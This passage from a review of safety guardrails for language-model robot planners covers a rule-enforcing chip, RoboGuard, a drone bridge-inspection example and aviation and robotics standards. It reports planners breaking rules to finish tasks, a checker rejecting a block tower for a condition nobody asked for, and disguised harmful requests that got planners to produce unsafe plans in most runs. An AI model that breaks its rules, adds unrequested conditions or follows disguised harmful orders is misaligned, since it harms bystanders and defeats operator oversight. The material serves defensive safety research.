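The team then gave a four-legged Spot robot up to ten rules per task. With the chip, the robot followed all the rules and completed 98% of the tasks. When given the rules in plain words instead, the planner completed as many tasks but followed the rules in only 34% of runs, and in none with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The robot with the chip gave up, while the other planners tried to finish and broke the rules. All these tests assumed that the robot had correct information about where things were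 and no mechanical faults.

### RoboGuard

The safety chip needs someone to write a rule for each object or room. A robot that enters an unfamiliar building has no such list. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from a few general rules and turns them into specific rules for the robot's surroundings. In the tests, the general rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

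RoboGuard has two parts. In the first, a language model receives the general rules, a description of the robot's functions and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the routes between them. The model works through the rules one by one and writes temporal logic formulas that apply them to that place. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, a formula may forbid the robot from going there. The model never receives the user's order, so a malicious order cannot influence the formulas it writes.

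The second part is ordinary code. It writes the planner's proposed actions as a sequence of symbols and follows the sequence through a chart of states made from the formulas. If the sequence ends in a permitted state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, the code discards the plan and keeps only the safety formula. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the safety formula, whatever the planner proposed.

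Tests of RoboGuard used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Some requests were plain, and others were worded to get past the planner's own refusals.

| Type of request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguise generated by software | 92.3% | 2.3% |
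| Disguise generated with full access to RoboGuard's workings | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard let the robot complete all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 disguised harmful requests, which had all succeeded without it. With 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The remaining failures came from the first part, when the language model wrote an incomplete formula. To write a complete one, it sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the team removed the written reasoning, the share of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard is therefore only partly a fixed check, because a language model decides what the formula should contain and no expert reads it before the code enforces it exactly.

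The map is another weak point. In one test, the robot was ordered to collide with a person who was not yet on the map. RoboGuard let the robot explore, then wrote a rule against approaching the person once the robot's sensors had detected them. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly wrong map would make RoboGuard fail, and that its logic may not suit dangers that depend on how the robot moves, such as how quickly it can brake.

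### Would these checks save the bridge inspection?

Suppose the town has three bridges and the operator wants the north and south ones. The table shows what each kind of safeguard could do about four mistakes.

| Mistake | Fixed check | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The route crosses the school grounds | The fence stops the drone | The route on the map crosses the school |
| The fence surrounds the old school building | No effect, because the fence is in the wrong place | The shaded area on the map is in the wrong place |
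| The drone films the third bridge instead of the south one | No effect, because the flight breaks no limit | The read-back names the wrong bridge |
| The deadline applies to only one bridge | No effect, unless someone has entered the deadline separately | The second bridge has a late finishing time |

A fixed check can keep the drones away from the school because the school doesn't move, so someone can enter its boundary once and test it. But the bridges to film change with each order. Code could refuse any bridge that the roads department doesn't own, but if the department owns all three, the wrong one would still pass. To reject it, the code would need a correct reading of the order, which the interpreter failed to produce.

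RoboGuard would not help either, because the model that writes its formulas does not receive the order. This protects the model from a malicious operator but also prevents it from comparing the plan with the order. PerceptTwin includes a second language model that receives the order, checks the simulated result, and reports whether the plan was unsafe, incorrect or correct. With feedback from the simulation and this checker, GPT-5's success rate on five tasks rose from 24% to 88%.

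That is a large improvement, but such a checker relies on the same ambiguous words as the planner. If "the two bridges" does not identify the bridges, the second model's choice is also a guess. Gauthier and colleagues also saw the checker twice reject a tower of blocks for not being inside a box, which nobody had asked for.

Only the operator can reliably notice that the system has chosen the wrong bridge, and only if the system shows which one it has chosen. If the operator misses the mistake at first, the damage depends on how much time is left when they notice it. If the drone sends back its first picture with the bridge's name in minute 3, the operator may still have time to redirect it to the right bridge before the deadline.

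### What the standards require

No published aviation standard yet explains how to show that an AI component is safe enough, according to Ramos Silva and Burke. The first such standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in November 2026. Its first edition will cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further in the draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, the only regulator's guidance that deals with language models. It treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the company using the model cannot control its design. Aviation grades components by how serious a failure would be, and the draft allows such a model only up to level D, the lowest level that carries any requirements. The model must also not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation.

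For the bridge inspection, this would mean an operator could not use the fact that the model usually understands "stay away from the school" to argue that the flight is safe. The safety case would have to rest on a monitor and a stop control beneath the model, and engineers would have to show that both are reliable. Ramos Silva and Burke reach the same conclusion about their own system, whose monitor does not yet meet that requirement.

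For its highest level of automation, EASA proposes a separate oversight system that uses different technology from the AI. It would monitor the AI, restrict or override it, and alert the operator. DroneServer restricts the model but does not alert anyone. EASA's guidance is a non-binding draft and may change.

Standards for ground robots are older and cover stopping a machine more than understanding an order. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that overrides the robot's other controls. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires evidence that a safety function will work when needed. Yang and colleagues included an expert's check of every formula with that standard in mind. They say their approach could in principle meet it, but they did not try to show that it does.
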